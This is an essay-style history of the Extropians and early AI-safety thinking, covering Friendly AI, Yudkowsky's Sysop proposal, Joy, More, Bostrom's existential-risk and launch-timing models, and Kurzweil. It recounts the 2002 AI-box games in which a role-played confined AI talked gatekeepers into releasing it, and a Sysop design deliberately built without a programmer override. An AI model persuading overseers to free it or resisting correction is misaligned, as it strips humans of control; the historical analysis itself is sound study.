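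Sabine Atkins introduced herself to the Extropians that September in Atkins (2000), *Introducing another Atkins*. She had subscribed to the list at the end of 1998 and met her husband Brian there, but had posted very little. She had moved from Germany to the United States in July, the month the new institute was founded. She signed the message as a director of the new institute and a member of the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky's signature that March had also listed Extropy Institute membership.

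This is a very direct link between the Extropians and AI safety. The list brought the founders together, and their institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. But its official mission in 2000 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," not to hold AI back.

The institute soon changed its method. By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete. He wrote that a new AI industry might not be necessary and that a private team would design the seed AI without releasing the code. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. He did not mention any danger in giving strangers the program.

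### Friendly AI as a fallback

The first version of what became Friendly AI appears in the March 2000 argument with den Otter. Yudkowsky still hoped that a seed AI would discover an objective morality, but in case it found none, he planned to give it what he called "suggestions", which would lead to the happiest possible outcome for humanity. He wanted the AI to understand the desires behind these suggestions well enough to recreate any that were deleted and add any he had forgotten, rather than follow them as fixed rules. He hoped this would avoid the problem he had described to Bostrom, in which a machine obeys a bad definition for ever.

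He developed the subject at length in "Creating Friendly AI". Timelines dates the first public version to 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 to 15 June. Friendly AI was his name for an AI designed so that its goals stay good for people as it improves itself. Designing such an AI makes sense only if its builders can influence its goals, a point Bostrom had made in 1998.

Yudkowsky did not slow down at this point, and he explained why in his autobiographical series. He had begun to work on Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no objective meaning. This let him doubt his old premise gradually, first admitting a 10% chance that he was wrong and then a 20% chance. At each step he could repair the argument for what he was already doing, so he never had to face one large mistake. He still believed that governments could do nothing sensible about AI and that scientific secrecy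 was bad, and he meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

The records mostly support this account. In July 2001, a month after publishing version 1.0 of "Creating Friendly AI", the institute began work on Flare, the programming language that the *Plan* had proposed as a step toward AI. The 2000 messages also contain the contingency plan, a year before Yudkowsky wrote about it at book length. He also quoted his father in both the *Plan* and *Raised in Technophilia* as saying that modern government would have outlawed the car to protect saddle makers.

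His recollections conflict with the records on two points. He remembered having assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but in March 2000 he was openly saying that it might wipe out humanity. He did not believe that anyone could do much about it. He also gave his 2001 self some credit for abandoning the open-source project, but he had already abandoned it in 2000 for technical reasons, so even this change had little to do with worries about safety.

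Timelines places the larger change later, between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The fallback then became the whole problem, because a mind that does not discover the right goals will keep whatever goals its builders gave it, including accidental ones. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he also rejected the idea that the deadline excused building a superintelligence on a best guess, since a good reason to rush does not make a wrong guess any safer.

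In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He succeeded both times, which lent some support to Vernor Vinge's argument that confinement would fail. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. In an update that April, Yudkowsky said he needed extremely bright programmers and hoped to attract them with a book on rational thinking. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This was a change from 1998, when he had wanted the machine to seek moral truth even if this was bad for people.

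### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's early idea of a good outcome was more controversial on the list than his deadlines. In it, a single superintelligence would run the physical world much as an operating system runs a computer. He called this superintelligence the Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer system. People could do what they liked with their share of the world's resources, but any attempt to harm someone else would fail. He wanted the Sysop to be friendly "while preserving individual rights", and said he was not asking it to plan the best of all possible worlds.

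Yudkowsky defended the idea as a peace treaty. He argued that if a thousand people uploaded themselves and became superintelligent, and attack was easier than defence, they would fight until one of them owned everything. But owning the whole solar system would not be a thousand times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it, so each of them should prefer a guaranteed share to a one-in-a-thousand chance of the whole. Since none of them could trust the others to enforce the agreement, they would do better to build a machine to enforce it. Yudkowsky had considered giving the machine's programmers a way to override it, but decided that the anxiety an override would cause outweighed the danger of not having one.

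Den Otter compared the Sysop to a government that puts a chip in every citizen to correct harmful behaviour. He wrote that most people on the list would be outraged by that, and asked why greater intelligence should make the same coercion acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that transhumanists distrusted government because of the historical record of governments, which consist of people, and people evolved to be corruptible. He argued that a machine without that evolutionary history was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after human women. Two months earlier he had announced in his signature that he was voting for Libertarians, but he now wrote "Screw personal independence and all such slogans", arguing that the fundamental principle of transhumanism was rationality.

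Another member preferred mutually assured destruction to a Sysop, but Yudkowsky thought such deterrence wouldn't work for nanotechnological weapons or superintelligences. A year later, Jim Fehlinger asked whether people could leave if the Sysop went wrong after thousands of years. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program a Sysop directly. He was only predicting that a Friendly superintelligence would choose to act as one, and that it would stop if the arrangement no longer served people.

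Anders Sandberg made the most searching criticism in August 2001. Brian Atkins had asked what stable outcome there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. Sandberg answered that stable states are dead ones, and that a free and growing society would produce both disasters and countermeasures. He argued that an enlightened despot fails because no ruler can know what everyone wants. A machine that tried to find out would need to process about as much information as the rest of society combined, and as society grew more complex, the machine would have to grow with it or hold it back. He added that some dangers are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can determine whether they are dangers. A Sysop could either forbid everything it could not check, which would stifle the growth that transhumanists wanted, or let some of these risks through.

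The objection about information is weaker against a Sysop that only prevents harm, since it would not have to know what everyone wants. The objection about undecidable dangers still applies, because the Sysop would have to recognise an attack. But Sandberg's own alternative offers no way to recognise every danger either. It relies on some people being far enough away, or different enough, to survive a mistake. That helps only if the disaster is local, so the argument depends on how many of the possible disasters would reach everybody.

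Yudkowsky gave up the Sysop idea in December 2001, after Robert Bradbury described life under a Sysop as depending on an overlord's favours. Yudkowsky complained that a substantial minority of people, "including Extropian Elders", could not help seeing the Sysop as a tribal chief. He told everyone to consider the idea "junked" and insisted that it had never been part of Friendly AI or of the institute's purpose. He had not accepted the objections, and still argued that a mind with no wish to boss people around could protect their freedom as reliably as a law of physics. The critics could fairly answer that nobody yet knew how to build such a mind, and Yudkowsky soon came to think that building one was the hard part.

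### From one machine to none

David McFadzean, the former list administrator who wrote *The Future Is Extropian*, heard Yudkowsky present the Sysop in person. In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (September 2025), he recalls that it was Yudkowsky's first public talk, given at a Foresight Institute conference, and that the audience of five found the idea amusing and criticized it good-naturedly. He dates the talk to about 2001, but it may have been earlier, because the list was debating the Sysop by March 2000 and Sabine Atkins mentioned in September 2000 that Yudkowsky had already held a session on the *Plan*. In 2002, McFadzean became the second gatekeeper whom Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded to release it.

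McFadzean credits Yudkowsky with making people take existential risk seriously, but thinks Yudkowsky has made the same mistake twice. In McFadzean's account, Yudkowsky first believed that one machine had to control everything, and now believes that any superintelligence will kill everyone and calls for a worldwide ban. McFadzean calls both positions absolutist. He argues that no decree can stop people from acting, adapting and finding other routes, so they should try to make good futures more likely instead of trying to close off all the bad ones.

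The best reply is that the two positions share a belief about the world, which may be true whatever one thinks of Yudkowsky's temperament. He has long thought that the first superintelligence would probably settle the future for good. That is a reason to build it if people know how to give it the right goals and a reason to stop if they don't, and he changed his mind about whether they do. The policies also forbid very different things. A Sysop would supervise every physical action that might hurt someone, whereas a ban on superintelligence would prohibit one kind of project and leave control over the rest of life spread among many people. And McFadzean's preference for adapting as one goes requires that people survive their mistakes, which Yudkowsky denies they would do with superintelligence.

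McFadzean has a stronger case when he doubts that a ban would work, and the *Plan* is good evidence for it. Its methods for escaping regulation, from offshore copies to anonymous programmers, would be just as useful to someone evading a ban today. But the *Plan* was vulnerable because the Last Program needed supercomputers that other people owned. Yudkowsky hoped that these owners would share his beliefs or "turn a blind eye", but a government that wanted to stop him could have started with them.

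## Two answers to dangerous technology, 2000 to 2006

In April 2000, a month after Yudkowsky called an AI's motives a coin toss, *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, which proposed stopping some kinds of research altogether. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He was not an Extropian, but the forecasts that alarmed him came from people close to the movement. Joy (2000) traced his worry to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. He also quoted Hans Moravec's prediction that, in a completely free market, robot industries would drive up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

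### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy worried most about self-replication, because an engineered virus or a microscopic robot, unlike a bomb, could copy itself and spread out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil, who said people had always accused him of being an optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

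Some people hoped to escape the danger by settling space, but Joy objected that this would abandon almost everyone. Eric Drexler had proposed a worldwide shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy thought the shield might malfunction and attack the living world. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

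Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that invents them may end up arming its enemies. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and people would lose some privacy and freedom of action. The precedent was also weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly went on making biological weapons.

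Extropians were unlikely to like Joy's plan to restrict knowledge and inspect laboratories, or his warning against pursuing near immortality if it made extinction more likely. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these technologies were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. Max More and Nick Bostrom developed longer answers and disagreed about how much proof of danger people should demand before acting.

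### More's Proactionary Principle

More drafted his answer in 2004, after an Extropy Institute meeting called the Vital Progress Summit. *The Proactionary Principle* credits the keynote speakers, including Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson, a co-founder of Drexler's Foresight Institute.

More was mainly arguing against the precautionary principle, a family of rules that environmental regulators use. The weaker versions let a government act against a possible serious harm before scientists are certain. The stronger ones forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* reproduces some of More's objections: the precautionary principle leaves out the benefits of technology, treats regulation as harmless, and unfairly puts the burden of proof on the innovator. These objections have more force against the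 stronger versions.

More reversed the burden of proof. The near-final text of *The Proactionary Principle*, which he posted to the Extropians list in November 2005, placed it on "those who propose restrictive measures". That text had ten component principles, while the version on his website had nine. Together they cover the following rules.

| Rule | What it asks of decision-makers |
|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Make those who want a restriction justify it |
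| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts and disinterested experts |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count lost benefits |
| Openness | Listen to everyone the decision may affect |
| Simplicity | Use no more complicated a method than the problem needs |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones |
| Symmetry | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard |
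| Proportionality | Restrict only harms that are both likely and severe enough, and no more than they warrant |
| Priorities | Put people before other species, and immediate threats before distant ones |
| Renewal | Set a time to reconsider the decision |

The most persuasive part of the principle is its requirement to count the losses that restrictions cause. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year and a regulator demands two more years of trials. During the delay, 20,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, and few of the bereaved will ever know that it could have helped. The extra trials are justified only if they prevent something worse. Econlib (2007) praised More for applying the economic idea of opportunity cost, the value of whatever a choice makes people give up. Kevin Kelly, who wrote about the principle on his website The Technium, also argued that the calculation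 should include the losses caused by inaction.

The principle does less for people harmed by someone else's innovation. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, pointed out that how much people want to know before acting depends on what they stand to gain or lose. A company profits from starting early, while people whose water it may contaminate would rather wait for better evidence. More's rule of openness allows these people to be heard, but they still bear the burden of proof.

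### Harms that allow no second try

More's principle works best when people can recover from a mistake. If a dangerous drug injures some patients, doctors notice, and a regulator can use the evidence to meet the burden of proof. Conclusive evidence that a technology causes human extinction would come only after everyone was dead. If More's burden requires a demonstrated harm, no one can meet it in time to prevent extinction.

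More's list of priorities does address permanent harm, but the priorities can conflict. As Econlib quotes it, the principle gives priority to "irreversible or persistent impacts over transient impacts." It also puts more certain threats before less certain ones and immediate threats before distant ones. Extinction caused by a new technology would be irreversible, but beforehand it is uncertain and usually seems distant. More did not explain how to weigh these priorities against each other.

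The passage also recommends the measure with "the highest expectation value". An expected value multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, even if nobody can prove that the danger is real. The principle could therefore justify a very strict restriction. But then the calculation would decide whether to restrict the technology, and the burden of proof would matter only when the calculation was too close to call.

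Judging each technology separately creates a further problem. If a civilisation allows 100 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying it, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all, even though each approval might have looked reasonable. A strong precautionary principle fails here too, because nobody could prove that a permanent ban is safe either. The banned technology might have prevented some other disaster.

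An interviewee in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* suggested combining the two principles, with the proactionary principle as the general rule and precaution as a limit on it. This combination might suit extinction risks well, but the interviewee still wanted advocates of precaution to prove their case each time.

### Bostrom on existential risk

Bostrom had rejected trial and error for such cases three years before More's first draft. He announced his paper on the Extropians list on 12 May 2001, in a message titled *Existential Risks*. In the published version of 2002, he thanks Robin Hanson, Brian Atkins and Bill Joy, and cites Joy's essay, Hanson's 1998 exchange on the singularity and an early version of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. The paper is one of the most direct links between the Extropians and the later study of existential risk, because Bostrom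 drew on their arguments as well as announcing it on their list.

Bostrom counted a disaster as existential only if it caused extinction or ruined humanity's prospects for good, so an ordinary world war or a decade of tyranny would not qualify if people could recover. In Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, the possible disasters fall into four groups:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, through accident or malice.
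- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to develop into something greater.
- **Shrieks** lead to an advanced civilisation that realises only a narrow part of what would have been desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow declines in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely "bang", his term for a sudden disaster that causes extinction. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

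This definition keeps much of Extropianism. Bostrom called a permanent halt to technology an existential disaster, even in a safe world, because people would never become "posthuman", his term for beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. A person who wanted humanity to stay as it is would see little wrong with that outcome. Under Bostrom's definition, a temporary pause could still prevent an existential disaster.

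Since people cannot learn from extinction, Bostrom wanted them to be "proactive", meaning that they should foresee new dangers and make sacrifices to prevent them. More later named his Proactionary Principle from the same root, but he used it to defend innovation against premature restrictions. Bostrom also rejected strong claims about the burden of proof as too simple. He argued that people should act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if they later learn that nothing could have gone wrong.

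He doubted that a ban could stop a commercially valuable technology, and a single violation of a ban on self-replicating weapons might kill everyone. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that vaccines, for example, would come before engineered diseases. He also thought that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the world, other countries might have to attack that country first. Such an attack would be far from the voluntary arrangements that Extropians preferred.

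Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies that should be developed faster. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could reduce other dangers, especially those of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2000. Both arguments depend on how much safer superintelligence would be if it came later, which Bostrom did not examine closely in 2002. He summed up his ethical advice in a rule he called "Maxipok": maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

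### The cost of delay in unborn lives

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated how many potential lives would be lost if humanity delayed settling space. He took the local supercluster, a huge group of galaxies, to contain about 10¹³ stars and assumed that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. Since a human life lasts two or three billion seconds, each second of delay loses roughly 10¹⁴ lives, or 100 trillion. If people lived as software on computers powered by the same stars, he estimated the loss at 10²⁹ lives a second.

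Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress, because a delay removes only a small part of the future, while extinction removes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so he wrote that the reduction would justify a delay of over ten million years.

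The result depends on strong assumptions. Bostrom was addressing utilitarians who think that creating a happy life is as good as saving one of the same value, and that a life matters equally whenever someone lives it. The result also holds only if the future is very long and roughly as valuable in one period as in another, and if the delay does not itself cause a disaster.

Changing one of these assumptions can overturn the figure. If people discount future value by 1% a year, postponing the entire future by one year reduces its present value by about 1%. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about one year. A person who thinks that nobody is harmed by never being born has even less reason to accept a delay of ten million years.

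### Counting only people alive today

About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all these deaths, and that a failed one would kill everyone. A year's delay would then allow 60 million deaths, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. The expected deaths and lives saved are equal when a year's delay lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points.

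This estimate of what superintelligence could do is generous. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.075 percentage points. The break-even point also falls slightly when the risk of a launch is high, because people who die during the delay might have died in the launch anyway. Under the original estimate, a reduction of about 0.6 points is enough at a 20% risk.

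Including future people changes the advice in some cases and reinforces it in others. The table assumes the same benefits and a future that lasts a billion years.

| Effect of a year's delay on extinction risk | Only people alive now count | Future people count as well |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2 points | Wait: this saves 160 million expected lives and costs 60 million | Wait, for a much stronger reason |
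| Falls by 0.1 points | Launch: waiting saves 8 million expected lives and costs 60 million | Wait |
| Rises by 0.1 points | Launch: waiting costs 68 million expected lives | Launch, for a much stronger reason |

The middle row shows the conflict most people have in mind when they set the interests of the living against those of the unborn. The last row shows a case that is easy to forget, in which delay raises the total risk. This can happen if another technology kills everyone in the meantime, or if a less careful group uses the time to get ahead. Concern for future generations is then a reason to move faster.

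In a note to *Existential Risks* in 2002, Bostrom acknowledged that if a good future must include the people alive today, then the 150,000 deaths each day were already part of a possible existential disaster. On that view, even a smooth transition 80 years later would come too late for almost everyone alive today. He called this a profound problem about what is valuable and left it unsolved.

### The best time to launch, according to Bostrom in 2026

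*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) returned to the interests of living people 24 years later, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In its simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence is built and humanity survives the launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

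The 97% figure is easy to misuse because it applies only to a choice between launching immediately and never launching, and it relies on a huge extension of life. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Most people could also choose to wait, and Bostrom's next model includes that option. It assumes that safety research reduces the danger by a fixed proportion each year.

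| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon makes it unnecessary. Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone and *h* the yearly death rate before launch. Waiting is worthwhile while *p* falls each year by more than about *h*(1 − *p*). In Bostrom's model, *h* is one in 40, or 2.5%. If research reduces *p* by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when *p* is still about 19%.

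That death rate is too high for the next few years. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which is about 62 million by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but it makes a child as likely to die next year as a 90-year-old. With a rate of 0.75%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years, and the risk at launch is about 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at higher rates as they age, but the correction still supports much more caution than the paper's main results do.

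Bostrom added several complications. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, a launch with a 50% risk and no prospect of safety progress changes from worthwhile to never worthwhile. If life after superintelligence is also much better, the best launch time moves earlier. He also argued that the old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not survive a delay, while young and healthy people can wait for better odds.

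His most practical result is that, under most of his assumptions, people should move quickly until AGI is ready and then pause briefly before releasing it widely. With an initial risk of 20%, the recommended pause ranges from nothing to 16 months. He assumed that safety researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished AGI to study, and that their progress would slow after the first year or so. The advice depends on this early burst of progress, and on developers being able to keep the AGI contained while they study it. Vernor Vinge had said in 1993 that confinement would not work.

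In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also listed ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, or build a system of control that outlasts the emergency. Work might move to less careful countries. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making AI's abilities jump more suddenly when it ends. A pause might also become permanent, which could be an existential disaster by his 2002 definition. He did not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

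In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Another critic, in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, expected people to quote its surgery comparison as though it supported speed in general. Bostrom answered that he had examined only the interests of existing people and would not defend this as the correct view all things considered.

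He left the case of future generations for later work, but the same rule gives a rough answer. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, ordinary deaths hardly matter and the drawback of waiting is that something else might cause extinction, so *h* should stand for the yearly chance of that. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, the danger from AI starts at 20%, and research reduces that danger by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 29 years, which leaves a risk of just under 1% at launch. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 1%, the best wait drops to about eight years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, likewise found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

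## Ray Kurzweil on accelerating returns and the dangers of AI, 1999 to 2026

In searching for the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that people can choose one. Ray Kurzweil, an ally of the Extropians, has long argued that nobody has much control over the pace of technology. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expects the singularity by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with their machines. The science writer Adam Becker, who quotes this forecast in *More Everything Forever* (2025), notes that Kurzweil treats an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.

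### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He thought technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand. Later engineers used existing computers to work out many of the details of new ones.

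*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, expresses this idea as a model. *V* is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

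Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), which is exponential growth. If *c*₁*c*₂ is 0.35 a year, for example, both knowledge and computing power double about every two years.

In Kurzweil's data, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by about 2000. He explained this acceleration by adding to his model the money spent on computers, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge in the model then grows as a double exponential, meaning the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

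The model assumes that a unit of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Robin Hanson had questioned this kind of assumption in 1998, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first. Hans Moravec thought another of Kurzweil's assumptions was too pessimistic. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it, and this small change makes progress become infinite at a definite date.

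| Assumption | Growth of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Power is proportional to knowledge, but discoveries get harder in proportion to what people already know | A straight line |
| Power is proportional to knowledge | Exponential |
| The same, with exponentially growing spending | Double exponential |
| Total power is proportional to the square of knowledge | Infinite at a definite date |
| Each addition to knowledge multiplies power | Infinite at a definite date |

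Moravec soon called his assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil doubted that knowledge could become infinite in a world of finite matter and energy. Choosing the right row requires evidence, so the equations alone cannot show that acceleration is inevitable.

### The evidence and the main objections

Kurzweil's best evidence was the price of computing. He estimated that imitating the functions of a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and his curve predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. That year, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, cost about $1,600 and performed about 83 trillion standard calculations a second. This is roughly 200 times less per dollar than he forecast, or about 25 times less if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use. Because the curve is so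 steep, these gaps amount to a delay of only four to seven years.

Kurzweil used the same steep growth to defend his dates against people who thought the brain was more complicated than he did. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated that underestimating the brain's complexity by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by only about nine years, and by a factor of a billion, about 24. These delays are short because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating. If computing power instead doubled steadily every two years, the delays would be 20 and 60 years.

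His book also charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. Critics objected that he had chosen milestones that fit the pattern. He answered with 15 lists, mostly by other people, that showed similar acceleration. This answers the charge of personal bias well, but anyone compiling such a list may remember recent events in more detail. Someone who picks events from 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago will find gaps of 900, 90 and 9 years, and would have found the same acceleration in any century.

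Another objection is that exponential growth levels off, as the speed of passenger transport did. Kurzweil agreed that single technologies follow an S-shaped curve, but argued that when one reaches its limits another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He also argued that transport speeds had levelled off partly because people could telephone or send documents electronically instead of travelling. The succession of computing technologies is evidence for his view, though it doesn't guarantee that the current one will have a successor. His answer on transport is weaker, because the trend continues only if we measure communication instead of travel speed.

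The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed the 1999 book for The New York Review of Books, asked why more computing power should produce more intelligence. Kurzweil accepted that computing power was not enough. He expected scientists to develop the necessary software by working out how the brain functions, which he thought they would do by 2029. AI companies instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data without a detailed model of the brain. Their success supports his emphasis on computing power more than his plan for the software.

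### The 2002 debate with Max More

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More and Kurzweil debated whether anything could slow technological progress. More called Kurzweil's analysis of trends the most persuasive anyone had produced, but said that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of any argument that something was inevitable. He worked with businesses that bought customer-management software but didn't change their procedures or their employees' incentives. He expected slow parts of society to hold back the fast ones, perhaps by two years, perhaps by 20.

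Kurzweil replied that farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed Intel. He compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He thought limits on stem cell research, for example, had pushed scientists toward better methods that did not need embryos. He added that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-term trends, and that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway.

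More's best guess for the date was the middle of the century, close to Kurzweil's 2045. Their larger disagreement was over whether the outcome depended on what people did. More thought that biological warfare or a cultural revolt could stop progress, and that even a local delay could kill a patient waiting for a treatment. He also worried about "Passive Singularitarians", including supporters of life extension who neglected their health because they trusted technology to cure ageing in time.

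More's view gives people a reason to work for progress, and he ended by hoping that the new technologies would come as soon as possible. But if progress depends on human effort, people who fear it can also try to stop it. Kurzweil's view implies that neither group would much change when the technologies arrive.

His equations do not imply this. In the basic model, if research stops for a year, everything afterward arrives a year late. If spending on computers keeps growing during the stoppage, the delay shrinks as growth speeds up, and falls to six months once the growth rate has doubled. To recover completely, progress would have to rebound as the economy did. But governments and companies still wanted better machines during wars and recessions, whereas a worldwide agreement to stop would restrain the people who normally make up the lost progress.

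A few months later, Yudkowsky, who still wanted to hasten the singularity, complained about this fatalism in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002). He wrote that Kurzweil resisted any suggestion that people could speed up or improve the singularity, because it implied that the singularity might fail without them. Yudkowsky had once asked him why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not accelerate technology. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary industrial progress that would produce superintelligence but not be changed by it.

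This opponent's account leaves out part of Kurzweil's position. In his debate with More, Kurzweil warned that technology could go badly wrong on the way to the singularity. He thought people could influence where technology led, even if they could hardly change its pace.

### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in 2005

Kurzweil devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the dangers. He took Bill Joy's fears of self-replicating technology seriously, and in their public debates he often ended up defending Joy's claim that such dangers were possible.

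He calculated, for instance, how quickly self-copying microscopic robots, or nanobots, could consume all living matter. Life on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and he assumed that a nanobot would need about a million of them. Starting from one nanobot, 130 doublings would use up all of this carbon. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours, although the nanobots would need weeks to travel around the world. An attacker could avoid that delay by first spreading them too thinly for anyone to notice. Fifty more doublings, or about 90 minutes, would then be enough to consume all living matter.

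Kurzweil nevertheless rejected Joy's remedy in its broad form. He thought that only a totalitarian world government could stop whole fields of research, and that the work would continue underground among the least responsible people. He did support narrow restrictions, including a ban on machines that could replicate in the natural environment, with exceptions for a planetary defence system and space probes. He also thought that temporary moratoriums, like the ten-month pause in some genetic research in the 1970s, might sometimes be necessary.

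Above all, Kurzweil wanted defences to develop faster than weapons. He asked the US Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, and proposed quicker approval of medicines and random blood tests to detect unknown germs. He wanted an artificial immune system made of nanobots to defend against other nanobots. He was encouraged that an almost unregulated industry had kept computer viruses under control. But that industry had many chances to learn from its failures, while a defence against a 90-minute attack would have to work the first time. Kurzweil conceded that the defence would have to exist in advance, and that a hacker might turn it against the people it protected.

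This programme is hard to reconcile with his image of the stream, because if people can speed up defences, they have some control over the pace of technology. Kurzweil also complained in the book that activists had delayed Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. Yet in January 2020 he said that ethical debates had not delayed these technologies "for one week", a remark quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*.

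### No technical guarantee against strong AI

Each of Kurzweil's defences relied on a technology more powerful than the threat. Nanobots would stop engineered viruses, and "strong AI", his term for AI at or above human level, would stop hostile nanobots. He proposed no comparable defence against a hostile AI. He wrote that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", because a greater intelligence would always get around the precautions of a lesser one. He considered Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI useful for discussion but did not think it could guarantee safety.

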